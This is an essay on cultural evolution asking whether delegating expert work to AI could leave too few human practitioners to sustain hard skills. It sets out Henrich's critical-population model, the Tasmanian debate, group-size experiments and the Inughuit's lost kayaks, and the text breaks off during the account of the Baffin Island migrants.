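# Could reliance on AI leave too few human experts to keep a skill alive?

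## How many practitioners a skill needs

Many skills last only as long as people keep practising and teaching them. Surgeons and boatbuilders learn most of their work from people who already do it, and once too few of those people remain, the skill can decay or vanish even if books about it survive. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how skills and customs change as people copy one another, have tried to work out how many practitioners a skill needs. Their answer matters now because hospitals, software companies and laboratories are handing more and more expert work to AI systems. People who stop doing the work may lose the ability to do it unaided, and beginners may never gain it, which could leave too few human experts to keep the skill alive.

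AI can already do a good deal of expert work, at least where someone can check the answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this with the "time horizon", which is the time a person needs for software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR's November update added much longer tasks to the test (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who cites the news outlet The Information. The trend is more certain than the lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the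 human times could more than double or more than halve the horizons, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Models do worse where the work calls for judgment. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). All of these figures describe what a model can do in a test, and how much work people delegate to AI also depends on price, trust and law.

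### Who counts, and what they pass on

A practitioner is someone who can do the skilled work unaided, to the standard the field requires. Job titles are a poor guide to who qualifies, because a radiologist who can read scans only with software keeps the title but is no longer a practitioner of scan reading.

A skill's survival depends on its effective population, N, which is the number of people who learn the skill from one another. N can be much smaller than the total population. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. Excluding children and allowing for the division of work between men and women reduces N to about 1,000, and excluding people too old to take up new practices reduces it to 800. N can also be larger than a group if its members often mix with outsiders. A profession of 4,000 people may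 therefore have an N of 4,000 if they read each other's work and change employers, but if they are split among ten firms that keep their methods secret, they are closer to ten separate groups of 400.

Much of what practitioners pass on is tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully write down and which others learn mainly by working with them. An experienced welder can list the machine's settings but may be unable to describe how the right bead looks as it forms. A good archive is therefore only a partial substitute for living practitioners.

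The number of skilled practitioners can shrink in two ways without anyone leaving the profession. Deskilling is the decline of a skill in someone who once had it. Never-skilling is a newcomer's failure to acquire the skill because AI did the work on which newcomers used to practise. Deskilling reduces the number now, though some practitioners might regain the skill with practice. Never-skilling can go unnoticed for decades, until the older practitioners who still handle the hard cases retire.

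A skill can decline in some individuals without disappearing from a population. If one doctor gets worse at finding polyps, colleagues who kept in practice can still find them and teach others to. A study that measures a decline in individuals therefore does not show how many others have the skill, how well beginners learn from them, or whether there are enough of them to keep it alive.

### Henrich's model

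The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gave "enough" practitioners a precise meaning in a model he developed to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost bone tools, warm clothing and other difficult technologies after rising seas cut them off from Australia. He attributed the loss to a smaller pool of learners, though other researchers dispute this. The model applies beyond Tasmania and is simple enough to follow by hand.

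In a simple model, each of N people has a score, z, for skill, such as how straight an arrow shaft comes out or how many tumours a doctor finds. In each generation, every learner tries to copy the best practitioner. If copying errors cancel out on average, the average learner ends up as good as the old best, and a few lucky ones end up better. The next generation copies the luckiest of those, so skill climbs without anyone having to be a genius. This is how cumulative culture develops, meaning skills and knowledge built up over generations beyond what one person could invent.

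Real copying errors do not cancel out, because most learners fall short of the person they copy. They see only the behaviour and have to guess at the understanding behind it. Henrich considered whether learners might make up the difference by experimenting on their own, and judged it unlikely for most real skills, partly because of his time living among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon. Within a few generations, people have found the improvements that ordinary experience suggests, and the ones that remain are hard to work out.

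Two quantities describe the copying:

- α (alpha), the transmission loss, is how far the typical learner falls short of the person copied.
- β (beta), the spread, is how much learners differ in what they end up with after copying the same person.

α and β both depend on the task as well as the learner. If a task is easy to imitate, both are small. If nearly all beginners make the same mistake, α is large and β is small. If they make very different mistakes, both are large.

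Each learner's score comes from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its peak lies α below the score of the person copied, and β sets its width. A small part of the upper tail lies above that person's score, so a few learners surpass their teacher. Statisticians use this curve for the largest values in repeated samples, which suits a model in which everyone copies the best person. Henrich reran the analysis with a logistic curve instead and found no qualitative difference.

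The change in average skill from one generation to the next is then a gain minus a loss. The gain comes from copying the best person instead of an average one. In a pool of N people whose scores follow this curve, the best can be expected to stand β ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The loss comes from imperfect copying. The average learner falls short of the best by α − 0.577β, slightly less than α, because the long upper tail pulls the average above the peak. (The 0.577 is Euler's constant, a fixed number that comes with the Gumbel curve.) Subtracting the loss from the gain yields Henrich's equation:

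**change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)**

If the result is positive, the average practitioner of the next generation is better than today's, and if it is negative, worse. α pulls skill down. β pushes it up, even though it measures how unreliable copying is, because in this model the next outstanding practitioner is a learner whose copying errors happened to be improvements. N pushes skill up because the best member of a larger pool is better.

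Setting the change to zero and solving for N gives the critical population, the size below which average skill falls:

**N\* = exp(α/β − 0.577)**

The threshold depends only on the ratio α/β, so this ratio measures how hard a skill is to pass on. Each one-unit increase in the ratio multiplies the number of people required by about 2.7. The table gives the threshold for four values of the ratio, along with the change in average skill in pools of 4,000 and 1,000 people when β = 1.

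| α/β | Critical population N* | Change per generation, N = 4,000 | Change per generation, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.87 | +1.48 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

Take the row for 8. A pool of 4,000 gains 0.87 per generation, and a pool of 1,000 loses 0.52. The people in the smaller pool are no less able and copy no less carefully. They are just less likely to include someone exceptional. At this level of difficulty any one learner has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of surpassing the practitioner copied. The larger pool turns out 1.3 such learners per generation on average, and the smaller one gets a single such learner about every three generations, which is too seldom to make good the losses in between. (The break-even rate works out at a little over one every two generations, and it is nearly the same for any hard skill.)

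Scores in the model have no natural unit, but a loss of 0.52 per generation is about 0.4 of a standard deviation in skill among practitioners. After three generations, the average practitioner would rank below about 93% of the people who held the skill at the start. How many years that takes depends on the definition of a generation, which Henrich says can be an age cohort or the same group of people from one season to the next.

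Other researchers have reproduced these results by simulation. The textbook chapter *Demography* finds thresholds of about 639 for α/β = 7 and 4,806 for α/β = 9, a little above the formula's 616 and 4,550. Most of the gap arises because the simulated learners all start out equally skilled, so there is no outstanding person to copy in the first round. For an easier skill, Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 9* simulates α = 30 and β = 15, a ratio of only 2, and skill rises steadily in a pool of 100, though the formula requires only five. A shortage of experts therefore doesn't threaten skills that are easy to learn, so any worry about AI has to be about the difficult ones.

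### What the model leaves out

Some of Henrich's simplifications make skills look safer than they are. In his model, every learner finds and copies the best practitioner, but trainees in real professions mostly learn from whoever supervises them. Henrich considered a similar case, in which learners copy the best practitioner a share p of the time and their own parents otherwise. This multiplies the whole equation by p, so change slows down but the threshold stays the same. That result is optimistic because it implies that copying a parent loses no skill on average.

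Dividing a profession into separate pools matters more. With α/β = 7, a connected pool of 4,000 people gains 1.87β per generation, but if the same people are split into ten sealed pools of 400, each pool loses 0.43β. Mesoudi notes that recent research has shifted its focus from the number of people to who learns from whom.

In the model, average skill also rises or falls in a straight line indefinitely, which Mesoudi calls unrealistic. One fix is to let α grow as a skill becomes more elaborate, assuming that more elaborate skills are harder to learn. Skill then settles at a level the population can support. Henrich similarly suggests that after N drops, people end up with simpler techniques that the smaller pool can sustain.

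The largest gap is in measurement. Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would one day estimate α and β for different tools. For modern professions there seem to be no estimates, so nobody can say whether sustaining the skill of reading mammograms takes a pool of fifty people or five thousand. Rough guesses will not help much, because the threshold depends exponentially on α/β, and an error of 2 in that ratio changes the threshold by a factor of more than seven. The formula can show which changes push the threshold in the same direction and how they trade off against one another, but it cannot give a safe number of radiologists.

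### What delegation to AI would change

With that caution, the model can illustrate how AI might affect a skill, but it cannot forecast the effect. Henrich's model does not include machines, though other researchers have since written models that do. Rearranging the threshold formula gives the difficulty of the hardest skill that N practitioners can sustain: α/β = 0.577 + ln N. A profession of 10,000 well-connected practitioners can sustain a difficulty of 9.8. If delegation to AI removes 90% of them, the remaining 1,000 can sustain 7.5. A 90% loss lowers the sustainable difficulty by ln 10, or about 2.3, whatever the profession's initial size.

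Skills with a difficulty between 7.5 and 9.8 would therefore start to decline instead of improving. Easier skills in the same profession would keep improving, but more slowly. Henrich drew the same contrast for Tasmania, where stone tools got somewhat finer while harder crafts disappeared. So a profession could look healthy in its routine work while its hardest work got worse.

Worse training can do the same harm without any loss of practitioners. If it raises α by 2.3β, the effect on average skill is the same as losing nine in ten practitioners. Losing half the practitioners is equivalent to raising α by 0.7β, so that loss combined with training bad enough to raise α by 1.6β would also have the same effect. Delegation might raise α because AI first takes over the simple cases, which beginners used to start on. Trainees who once watched an expert work through a problem may now see a finished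 answer and an expert who approves it. Detecting the whole problem would therefore require both counting experts and testing trainees.

AI may also make it harder to tell whom to copy. In an appendix, Henrich considers learners who cannot observe skill directly and must infer it from success, as when a young hunter copies whoever brings home the most game. These learners can identify the most skilled people only as well as success reflects skill. If every practitioner's results come from the same software, they do little to help a trainee identify the few who could work without it.

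AI tutoring could also reduce the number of practitioners a skill needs. *Demography* points out that teaching could lower α considerably, and a patient AI tutor with unlimited worked examples might teach very well. A tutor that cut α by 2.3β would fully offset the loss of 90% of practitioners. But β might fall too. The model relies on differences among learners to produce the next outstanding practitioner, and learners who all learn from one system may converge on the same habits, including the same mistakes. If α and β both halved, the threshold would not change.

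A stronger objection is that learners could copy the AI itself. Where a system does the work better than any person and can show how, the quality of the best example no longer depends on the number of human practitioners, so Henrich's threshold no longer applies. This seems right, provided people can follow how the system works, which a correct answer alone does not guarantee, and still put in the practice. But it also makes the human skill depend on the system's continued presence, which is awkward if human experts are needed to catch its errors or take over when it fails.

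### Three routes to loss

A skill can disappear because its practitioners fall below the critical population, because its last few holders happen to die or leave, or because everyone stops practising for a time. These causes have different warning signs and different remedies.

In Henrich's equation, a skill declines gradually. It still has practitioners, but each generation is on average somewhat worse than the one before. The decline can go unnoticed because people judge their colleagues against other colleagues. An occasional brilliant individual does not reverse it. Henrich stresses that people in a pool below the threshold can repeatedly reinvent a lost technique, but will lose it each time because too few learners copy it well enough to preserve it. A larger pool, better connections within it, or better teaching can help the skill survive.

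A skill with only a handful of practitioners can be lost by chance, even if it is not especially hard to learn. Cultural evolution researchers call this drift. Henrich gives the example of ten adults, eight of whom make barbed spears and two simple ones. In a next generation of twenty, sixteen would be expected to make barbed spears, but in such a small group chance could reduce that to eight. A few such accidents in succession would eliminate the barbed spear, however useful it was. Similarly, if each of a skill's last three experts has a one in ten chance of leaving before training a successor, and the chances are independent, the skill has a one in a thousand chance of being lost. With a single expert, the chance is one in ten. The risk with three is often higher than this calculation suggests, because experts hired in the same wave also retire together.

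The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers wrote in 1912 that the people of the Torres Islands, in the north of what is now Vanuatu, no longer made the seagoing canoes in which their ancestors must have arrived. They had the materials, but used bamboo rafts too flimsy for travel beyond their own islands. Henrich grants that Rivers's evidence is too thin to show which process caused the loss. People on the neighbouring Banks Islands had also lost their canoes, but by the mid-nineteenth century some had begun to build them again, though crudely. Such a recovery fits chance loss better than decline below a threshold, because a skill lost by chance can return once somebody works it out again. A few deliberately trained successors may be enough to protect a skill against chance loss.

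A break in practice can happen even when a skill has many competent practitioners and no bad luck is involved. If orders stop or a machine takes over the task, they all stop practicing at once. For some years nothing seems lost, because the practitioners are alive, their notes are on file, and a survey would count them all as qualified. But Henrich's equation assumes that learners in each generation can watch someone at work, which they can't do during a break. Documents preserve only what practitioners managed to write down, and the tacit part of the skill survives only in memories that fade. If practice resumes while the former practitioners can still return, they will be rusty but able to teach. Once they are gone, newcomers have only the written record to copy from, and α may be far larger than it ever was for an apprentice.

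Handing a task over to AI completely would be a break in practice in this sense, even in a profession that started with many times its critical population. The time left to reverse it would depend on how long the last people who did the work remain able and willing to teach it.

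## Tasmanian toolmaking and the dispute over population size

Henrich built his model to explain what happened in Tasmania, and most arguments about the model still begin there. Aboriginal people have lived in Tasmania for about 34,000 years, and their community survived British colonisation and lives there today. If Henrich is right, having fewer learners was enough to make capable people lose some of their most useful techniques, and the same could happen to a profession. His critics answer that the Tasmanian evidence doesn't show this, and that population size explains little about toolmaking elsewhere either.

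### The archaeological record

During the last ice age, people could walk to Tasmania from the Australian mainland. Rising seas flooded the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, leaving a strait that is now about 200 km wide. When Europeans began to describe Tasmanian life, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, and men hunted with one-piece spears, stones and throwing clubs. Aboriginal people across the strait had almost all of these tools and hundreds of more specialised ones, including spear-throwers, boomerangs and several kinds of net.

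That gap doesn't prove that Tasmanians lost anything, because mainlanders could have invented some of their tools after the sea rose. Henrich himself describes techniques that Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed". Excavations provide better evidence of loss. At Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago, after Tasmanians had been making them for more than 14,000 years.

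Fish seem to have supplied about a fifth of the meat people ate between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, but by about 3,800 years ago fish bones, too, had disappeared from sites all over the island. This part of the record is less secure. The archaeologist Everett Bassett has suggested that the fish bones came from the guts of seals that people butchered, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich points out that seal bones continue to appear after the fish bones stop, and that his argument doesn't depend on fishing.

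The evidence that Tasmanians lost warm clothing is more indirect. Aboriginal people in southern Australia wore snug possum-skin cloaks, while Tasmanians at the time of European contact draped wallaby skins over their shoulders and greased their exposed skin. Wear marks on Palaeolithic bone tools and comparisons from Aboriginal Australia suggest that Tasmanians had made warm clothes with some of the tools they later lost, so the tools and the clothes may have disappeared together.

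Stone tools, meanwhile, improved, becoming smaller and finer, and people made them from stone from further away. Henrich's model allows for this, because easier skills have lower critical populations. The improvement also counts against an older, uglier reading of the record, the "slow strangulation of the mind" that the archaeologist Rhys Jones wrote of in 1977. In Henrich's model, Tasmanians have the same abilities as everyone else and differ only in how many people they can learn from.

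The pace of the decline is harder to fit to the equation. Bone tools took about 3,500 years, or some 140 generations, to go from a quarter of the tools at Rocky Cape to none. A pool 40% below its critical population loses about 0.4 of a standard deviation of skill per generation. At that rate, the craft would have disappeared within a few centuries. Even a fall of ten standard deviations would take 140 generations only if the pool stayed within about 9% of the critical population throughout. The loss may have been slower because people moved to easier versions of the craft. The pool may also have shrunk gradually, since the sea kept rising for 6,000 or 7,000 years after it first cut the island off. Both explanations require additions to the equation that nobody can check against the evidence from Rocky Cape.

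Some archaeologists think that Tasmanians gave these things up because they were no longer worth the effort. They suggest that grease and ochre may have kept out the cold better than clothes did, and that hunting seals and seabirds may have been a better use of time than fishing. In response, Henrich compares the Tasmanians with people who lived in a similar or harsher climate. The Yahgan and Ona of Tierra del Fuego, ten degrees further south, also hunted seals and birds, but they had bows, seal nets, barbed spears, and sewn capes and leggings. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took fourteen steps and seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and were in contact with larger groups to the north.

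Henrich also uses a count of tool parts by the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt, who compared the food-getting technology of 23 foraging peoples. Tasmanians tied for the lowest count with the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off tropical Australia who had little contact with the mainland. These comparisons suggest that climate is unlikely to explain the whole Tasmanian pattern. Isolation fits them well, but the sample includes so few isolated peoples that other explanations could fit too.

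### Easy skills and hard ones

The model predicts that a shrinking pool of learners will lose its hardest skills first, and the Tasmanian case is weakest on this point. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, accept that Tasmanians stopped making bone points, probably about 4,000 years ago, and regard this as the only well-established loss on Henrich's list. But bone points were easy to make, since a person only had to break a long bone and rub the broken end against something rough. Long after they stopped making them, Tasmanians were still weaving baskets, building bark canoes and waterproof shelters, mining and preparing ochre, and teaching their children a large repertoire of songs, dances and stories. According to the model, bone points should have been among the last things lost.

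Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They left the Tasmanian record for a separate paper, but a footnote to their long appendix suggests how they would defend their use of it as evidence. They want the bone tools judged together with everything people did with them. Their example is the bow. Someone who forgets how to make a bowstring loses the use of the whole bow, not 10% of it, and everything that person knows about arrows becomes useless too. Similarly, a bone point may be simple to make even though cutting and sewing a fitted cloak with it is not, and people who could no longer sew the cloak would have had no need for the point.

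This is plausible, but hard to test, because skins rot. The two sides also disagree about what Tasmanians could do at the time of contact. Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy canoes among the difficult things that Tasmanians still made, whereas Henrich describes crude canoe-rafts that women pulled along while swimming beside them. Nobody has measured α/β, the model's gauge of difficulty, for any of these crafts, so both sides rely on their own judgment to rank them. Tasmania is at best consistent with Henrich's model and can't serve as a test of it.

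### Who learns from whom

Every learner in the basic model copies the best practitioner. Henrich defended this assumption as cautious, because if a small population loses skill even when its learners choose perfectly, real learners should lose more. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, agreed that the assumption was appropriate for explaining a loss, but he and three coauthors argued against it four years later in the joint critique.

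Vaesen and colleagues had good reason to question Henrich's assumption that learners always copy the most skilled person. The assumption makes it harder to show that a small population loses skill, but easier to show that a large one keeps it. Henrich needs to show both, because if skill was already declining when Tasmania was joined to the mainland, the rising sea didn't start the decline. In simulations where learners copied whatever was most common, or only their own parents, Vaesen and colleagues found no link between population size and skill. When learners copied at random, the link held only over a certain range of population sizes. The researchers also cite field studies in which people in small societies learned mostly from their parents.

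Henrich and colleagues answered that the model can hold even if people don't always copy the most skilled person. In their account, children first learn from their parents and later learn from someone else if they meet someone clearly better. They think many field studies miss the later stage because researchers asked people whom they had learned from, and people tend to name a parent. In a study of the Aka, foragers of the Congo Basin, most people said they had learned their skills from their parents, but the study also describes boys learning from great elephant hunters. The anthropologist Robert Aunger compared parents' food taboos with those of their adult children, also in the Congo Basin, and found that they didn't match. So at least some people in small societies seek out better people to learn from, especially for skills in which people differ a lot.

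The reply relies too heavily on Henrich's earlier result that mixed learning leaves the critical population unchanged, which holds only if copying a parent loses no skill on average. If copying a parent loses as much as copying anyone else, only the learners who copy the most skilled keep producing people at the top of the range, and the critical population rises from N\* to roughly N\*/p, where p is the share of learners who copy the most skilled. A skill that needs 616 people when everyone copies the most skilled would need about 1,230 if half of them did, and about 6,200 if a tenth did. Mixed learning therefore preserves the link between population size and skill, but each skill needs a larger population to sustain it.

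### How much an extra person adds

The effect of population size also depends on how common exceptional people are. Henrich's Gumbel curve has a long upper tail, so growing the pool continues to add people far above the average. An ordinary bell curve (the normal distribution) has a thinner tail, so once a pool is fairly large, adding people hardly raises the best score.

The table shows how far above average the most skilled person in a pool of each size is expected to be, in standard deviations of skill. This gap is also the largest average copying loss that a pool of that size can make up for in each generation.

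| Size of pool | Henrich's curve | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 7.2 | 3.9 |

When a pool falls from 10,000 people to 1,000, it loses 1.8 standard deviations on Henrich's curve but only 0.6 on the bell curve. To lose 1.8 on the bell curve, the pool would have to shrink to about 30 people. Vaesen, who reworked the model with the bell curve in 2012, concluded that Henrich's result still holds but that a given loss takes a bigger fall in population to explain. The difference is subtle per person lost, as Vaesen describes it, but when the pool shrinks by nine-tenths, the loss is two-thirds smaller on the bell curve.

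At least one study has measured which curve a real skill follows. Henrich and colleagues describe Adrian Bell's study of women in Tonga who were learning a difficult weaving technique. Bell found that their skill followed the Gumbel curve, and he used the results to estimate α and β. The estimates implied that the weavers could well lose skill if their teachers weren't good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact, and began to reconstruct it from a tattered specimen in a museum. But a study of one craft on one island can't establish which curve the skills of surgeons or programmers follow. The spread of skill could be quite different in a profession that examines its entrants and turns the weakest away.

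### Comparisons between societies

If population size matters, societies with more people should have more elaborate tools. Researchers have tested this by counting tools and their parts in many societies and comparing the counts with population. Other factors could also affect the counts, such as how risky the local food supply is or how often people move camp, so Vaesen and colleagues considered only studies that tested population alongside at least one other factor. They found eight. Two supported a population effect, one in ten groups of fishers and farmers in Oceania and the other in 45 small-scale societies that herded or farmed. The other six found no population effect after accounting for the other factors, and four of those linked elaborate tools only to a risky environment.

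Henrich and colleagues object to the score. They say that several of the six studies reuse the same data and that one contains no statistical test. Their main complaint is that the theory concerns the effective population, but most of the negative studies used census figures for small local groups that traded and married widely. One study treated nine Shoshone groups as separate populations. Henrich and colleagues compare this approach to looking for a link between the size of American cities and the number of different tools their inhabitants use.

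The census figures used in the negative studies also look doubtful. Of fifteen Native Californian groups with reliable counts, the figures match for only one. For another, they give 360 people where the better source gives 3,900. Errors like these tend to hide a real effect, so the negative results are weak evidence against the theory.

They are not evidence for it, however. Henrich and colleagues tried to add evidence from elsewhere, including studies in which languages with more speakers had more distinct sounds. Two of them, Derex and Mesoudi, later backed away from much of this evidence. In *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, they describe the language results as mixed and argue that there is no strong reason to expect larger populations to have more sounds, since languages also change in ways that make them easier to learn. They respond similarly to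 a failure to find more complex folk tales in larger populations. Longer stories aren't necessarily better, although tools with more parts often work better.

*Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* discusses a counterexample from the anthropologist Dwight Read, that small groups can also have very complex technology. A supporter of the model can reply that such groups were probably in contact with others. That may be true, but unless someone measures the contact, the same reply could explain away any awkward result. It would be similarly difficult to tell whether a modern profession was near its critical population, because membership lists, like censuses, count people without measuring the contact between them.

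### Experiments with groups of different sizes

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who can learn from whom, so contact doesn't have to be measured. In 2013 the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students watched demonstrations of how to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, then tried to make them. Between attempts they could look at one tool made by another member of the group, with the members ranked by score. In larger groups the tools deteriorated less often, improved more often, and were more likely to remain varied. Small groups tended to abandon the complex, well-rewarded tool for the simple one, which is what Henrich thinks happened in Tasmania. FORRT's *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*,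 an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one successful replication, from 2018.

Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, including Henrich, used chains of learners instead of fixed groups. Each "generation" learned an image-editing or knot-tying technique from the one before, and the techniques survived better when people had more demonstrators to learn from. In the larger condition, people could study the work of up to five demonstrators, and they mostly copied the most successful one. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, gave people half-finished jigsaw puzzles from the previous generation. The number of pieces placed rose over the generations when people saw three puzzles, but not when they saw only one. People who saw three seem to have gained by combining their predecessors' work, which isn't part of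 Henrich's model.

In their reply, Henrich and colleagues emphasized these results and credited them to independent researchers. But Derex, Mesoudi and Muthukrishna all signed that reply, so the outside replication is stronger evidence than the number of supporting studies.

Other experiments have found that larger groups do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. In 2010 Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen asked people to make paper planes after seeing one, two or three earlier planes, and seeing more didn't help. But everyone had the same total viewing time, so those with more planes had less time for each. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues corrected this in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), which tested 543 students over eight generations. When each student saw one plane from the previous generation, flights got 1.21 metres longer between the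 first generation and the last. With two planes flights got 0.22 metres longer, and with four they got 0.23 metres shorter, but neither change differed reliably from zero. Students in every condition were more likely to copy planes that flew well, but the more planes they saw, the less closely they copied any of them. Fay and colleagues suspect that four planes were too many to hold in mind at once.

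Students in this experiment who worked alone and built eight planes in a row improved by 1.38 metres, about as much as the single-plane chains. People can evidently get better at paper planes by trial and error. Henrich's model is about skills for which that isn't enough, so the experiment is limited evidence about difficult skills. Still, a larger number of people made the copying worse here, while the equation treats the number of people and the loss in copying as separate quantities. The students in Derex's and Muthukrishna's experiments avoided this problem because they could see scores and ignore everyone but the best.

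All these groups were far smaller than the hundreds or thousands of people the model requires for hard skills. The experiments can show that more people sometimes help, and under what conditions, but they can't identify a critical population size. Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments that support a group-size effect, but warn that most of them match Henrich's assumptions only loosely. This makes both the successes and the failures weaker tests of his model.

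Who is in contact with whom can matter as much as how many people there are. Derex and Robert Boyd asked players to find a series of innovations that would produce a virtual remedy to stop a virus from spreading, according to Electronic Specifier's *More connectivity does not always lead to more complex technology*. Players could refine an existing treatment or combine treatments that had developed along different lines. Some groups were fully connected, so everyone could see everyone else's work, and others were only partly connected. Derex and Mesoudi report that the fully connected players tended to settle on similar solutions, which left them with less to combine, and innovated more slowly. In later models, an intermediate level of contact works best because it prevents loss while keeping ideas different.

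### Professions with books, schools and specialists

The most important advantage a modern profession has over an island of foragers is specialization. Vaesen and colleagues point out that skill depends heavily on practice, so a population that loses its most gifted members can make up for it by practising more. Larger societies can also support specialists, who spend their working lives on a few hard tasks. Fewer people then share each skill, but its quality rises, whereas Henrich's equation implies that it would fall if nothing else changed. Vaesen and colleagues object that the two comparative studies that did find a population effect didn't allow for specialization, so the larger societies in them may have had more elaborate tools because they had more full-time toolmakers.

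Henrich and colleagues agree that specialization matters but think it results from the same process, because people divide up the work once there is too much for one person to learn. They also offer a case in which specialization made a skill fragile. In the 5th and 3rd millennia BCE, a few specialist potters in the Levant used wheel coiling, which was more efficient than the hand methods around them, and made pots only for an elite. At the end of each period, upheavals among the elites stopped the potters' work and the technique disappeared. It became permanent only later, when many more potters knew it. The archaeologist Valentine Roux, who studied these potters, thinks the earlier networks were too small to survive such shocks. Specialization had let a few people reach a high standard, but the skill depended on one group of customers.

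So critical population sizes worked out for village crafts don't carry over directly to professions. A few hundred neurosurgeons who operate every week may sustain a skill that ten times as many occasional surgeons could not. In the model's terms, practice reduces transmission loss, which can make up for smaller numbers. But delegation to AI can remove practice as well as people. A hospital could keep all its specialists while the hours each spends working unaided fall by nine-tenths. The number of jobs would stay the same, but the profession would have lost much of the practice that let so few people sustain the skill.

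Books and schools help in a different way. A school can put its best teacher in front of hundreds of students, which brings it closer to Henrich's assumption that everyone copies the best. Journals and conferences connect people who will never share a workplace. But they convey some kinds of knowledge better than others. Henrich and colleagues cite studies in which larger cities produce more patents and more inventors, and they attribute part of this to tacit knowledge, though they concede that a full explanation must include the division of labour. Much professional training still happens beside a particular senior colleague, and those trainees often have no more people to choose from when deciding whom to copy than a forager does.

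A profession whose members all consult one AI system may lose variety much as the fully connected players did. But Derex and Mesoudi suggest that skills that are hard to learn may need frequent contact, because a learner has to see them done many times. A profession that wanted to keep such a skill alive might do best with several close-knit training centres that use different methods and sometimes exchange people. Nobody seems to have tested that arrangement with a skill that takes years to learn.

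## Kayak building among the Inughuit of Greenland

The Tasmanian losses took thousands of years, and nobody recorded them as they happened. The Inughuit of northwest Greenland are a more recent case. In the mid-nineteenth century, explorers found that they had no kayaks, bows or fish spears, and within a few years migrants from Canada had taught them to make all three. The usual explanation is that a single epidemic killed everyone who knew how. Skills lost that way would disappear much faster than through gradual decline below a critical population. There is good evidence for the recovery, but the evidence for the epidemic is weaker than most retellings suggest.

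### Summers without boats

The Inughuit, also called the Polar Inuit, live farther north than any other civilian population. In *Qillarsuaq*, the historian Kenn Harper describes their world before European contact as a narrow strip of coast with glaciers on three sides and the sea on the fourth. The ice of Melville Bay had separated them from other Greenlanders for centuries.

The American explorers Elisha Kane and Isaac Hayes wintered with the Inughuit in 1853 and 1861. According to *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011), both reported that the Inughuit had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. Without bows they couldn't hunt caribou, which a hunter has to kill from a distance. Arctic char were plentiful in the local streams, but the Inughuit couldn't catch them efficiently without leisters. They could hunt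 seals for only part of the year.

The kayak mattered most in the short summer. The sea there is frozen for about ten months of the year, and the Inughuit were expert at hunting from the ice with harpoons. But without kayaks, they could not follow seals, walrus and narwhal into open water when the ice broke up. They had to stay on land, where they lived on meat stored in spring and on little auks, small seabirds they caught in nets on long poles.

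The Inughuit population was falling. *The Shepherd Of The High Arctic* (Kobalenko, 2011) says that about 140 people remained when the migrants arrived, and that one more bad hunting season could have wiped them out. That last claim may be exaggerated, since they had already lived without kayaks for decades, but it's hard to believe they had no use for a kayak.

### The epidemic

Boyd and colleagues call this the best documented case of a small, isolated population losing useful technology. In their account, an epidemic struck in the 1820s and killed the older people, who knew how to make the tools. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so the finished tools were buried too. A kayak left on the beach might have served as a model, much as a tattered museum specimen helped Tongan weavers recover a lost technique.

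The survivors remembered that kayaks, leisters (pronged fish spears) and bows had existed, but they couldn't work out how to make them. The design of Inuit bows may explain why. Elsewhere, a bowmaker could get enough power from a long stave of yew. Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler, so their bows had to be short, and a short bow breaks easily if it is thick. They made their bows thin and wide, curved them backwards before stringing them, and lashed a web of sinew along the back to take the strain. Someone who had only heard of such a bow would have had to rediscover all of this, with little wood to spare for failed attempts.

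Boyd and colleagues compare the Inughuit with the British sailors of Sir John Franklin's expedition, whose ships became trapped in the ice off King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in 1846. The sailors all died, many of them in a place where Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs, and survived with his crew. The Inughuit knew far more about the Arctic than Franklin's men did, so their failure to rebuild the kayak is more striking, if they had the materials.

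### The migrants from Baffin Island

The people who brought the skills back were running from a feud. Their leader was a shaman named Qillarsuaq (also spelled Qitdlarssuaq), who had killed a man on Baffin Island in the 1830s and fled north with his family and followers. They settled on Devon Island, where they met two British naval officers, Edward Inglefield in 1853 and Francis McClintock in 1858. Qillarsuaq seems to have learned from one of these meetings that other Inuit lived far to the northeast. Harper thinks it was the 1853 meeting, and Kobalenko thinks it was the 1858 one.

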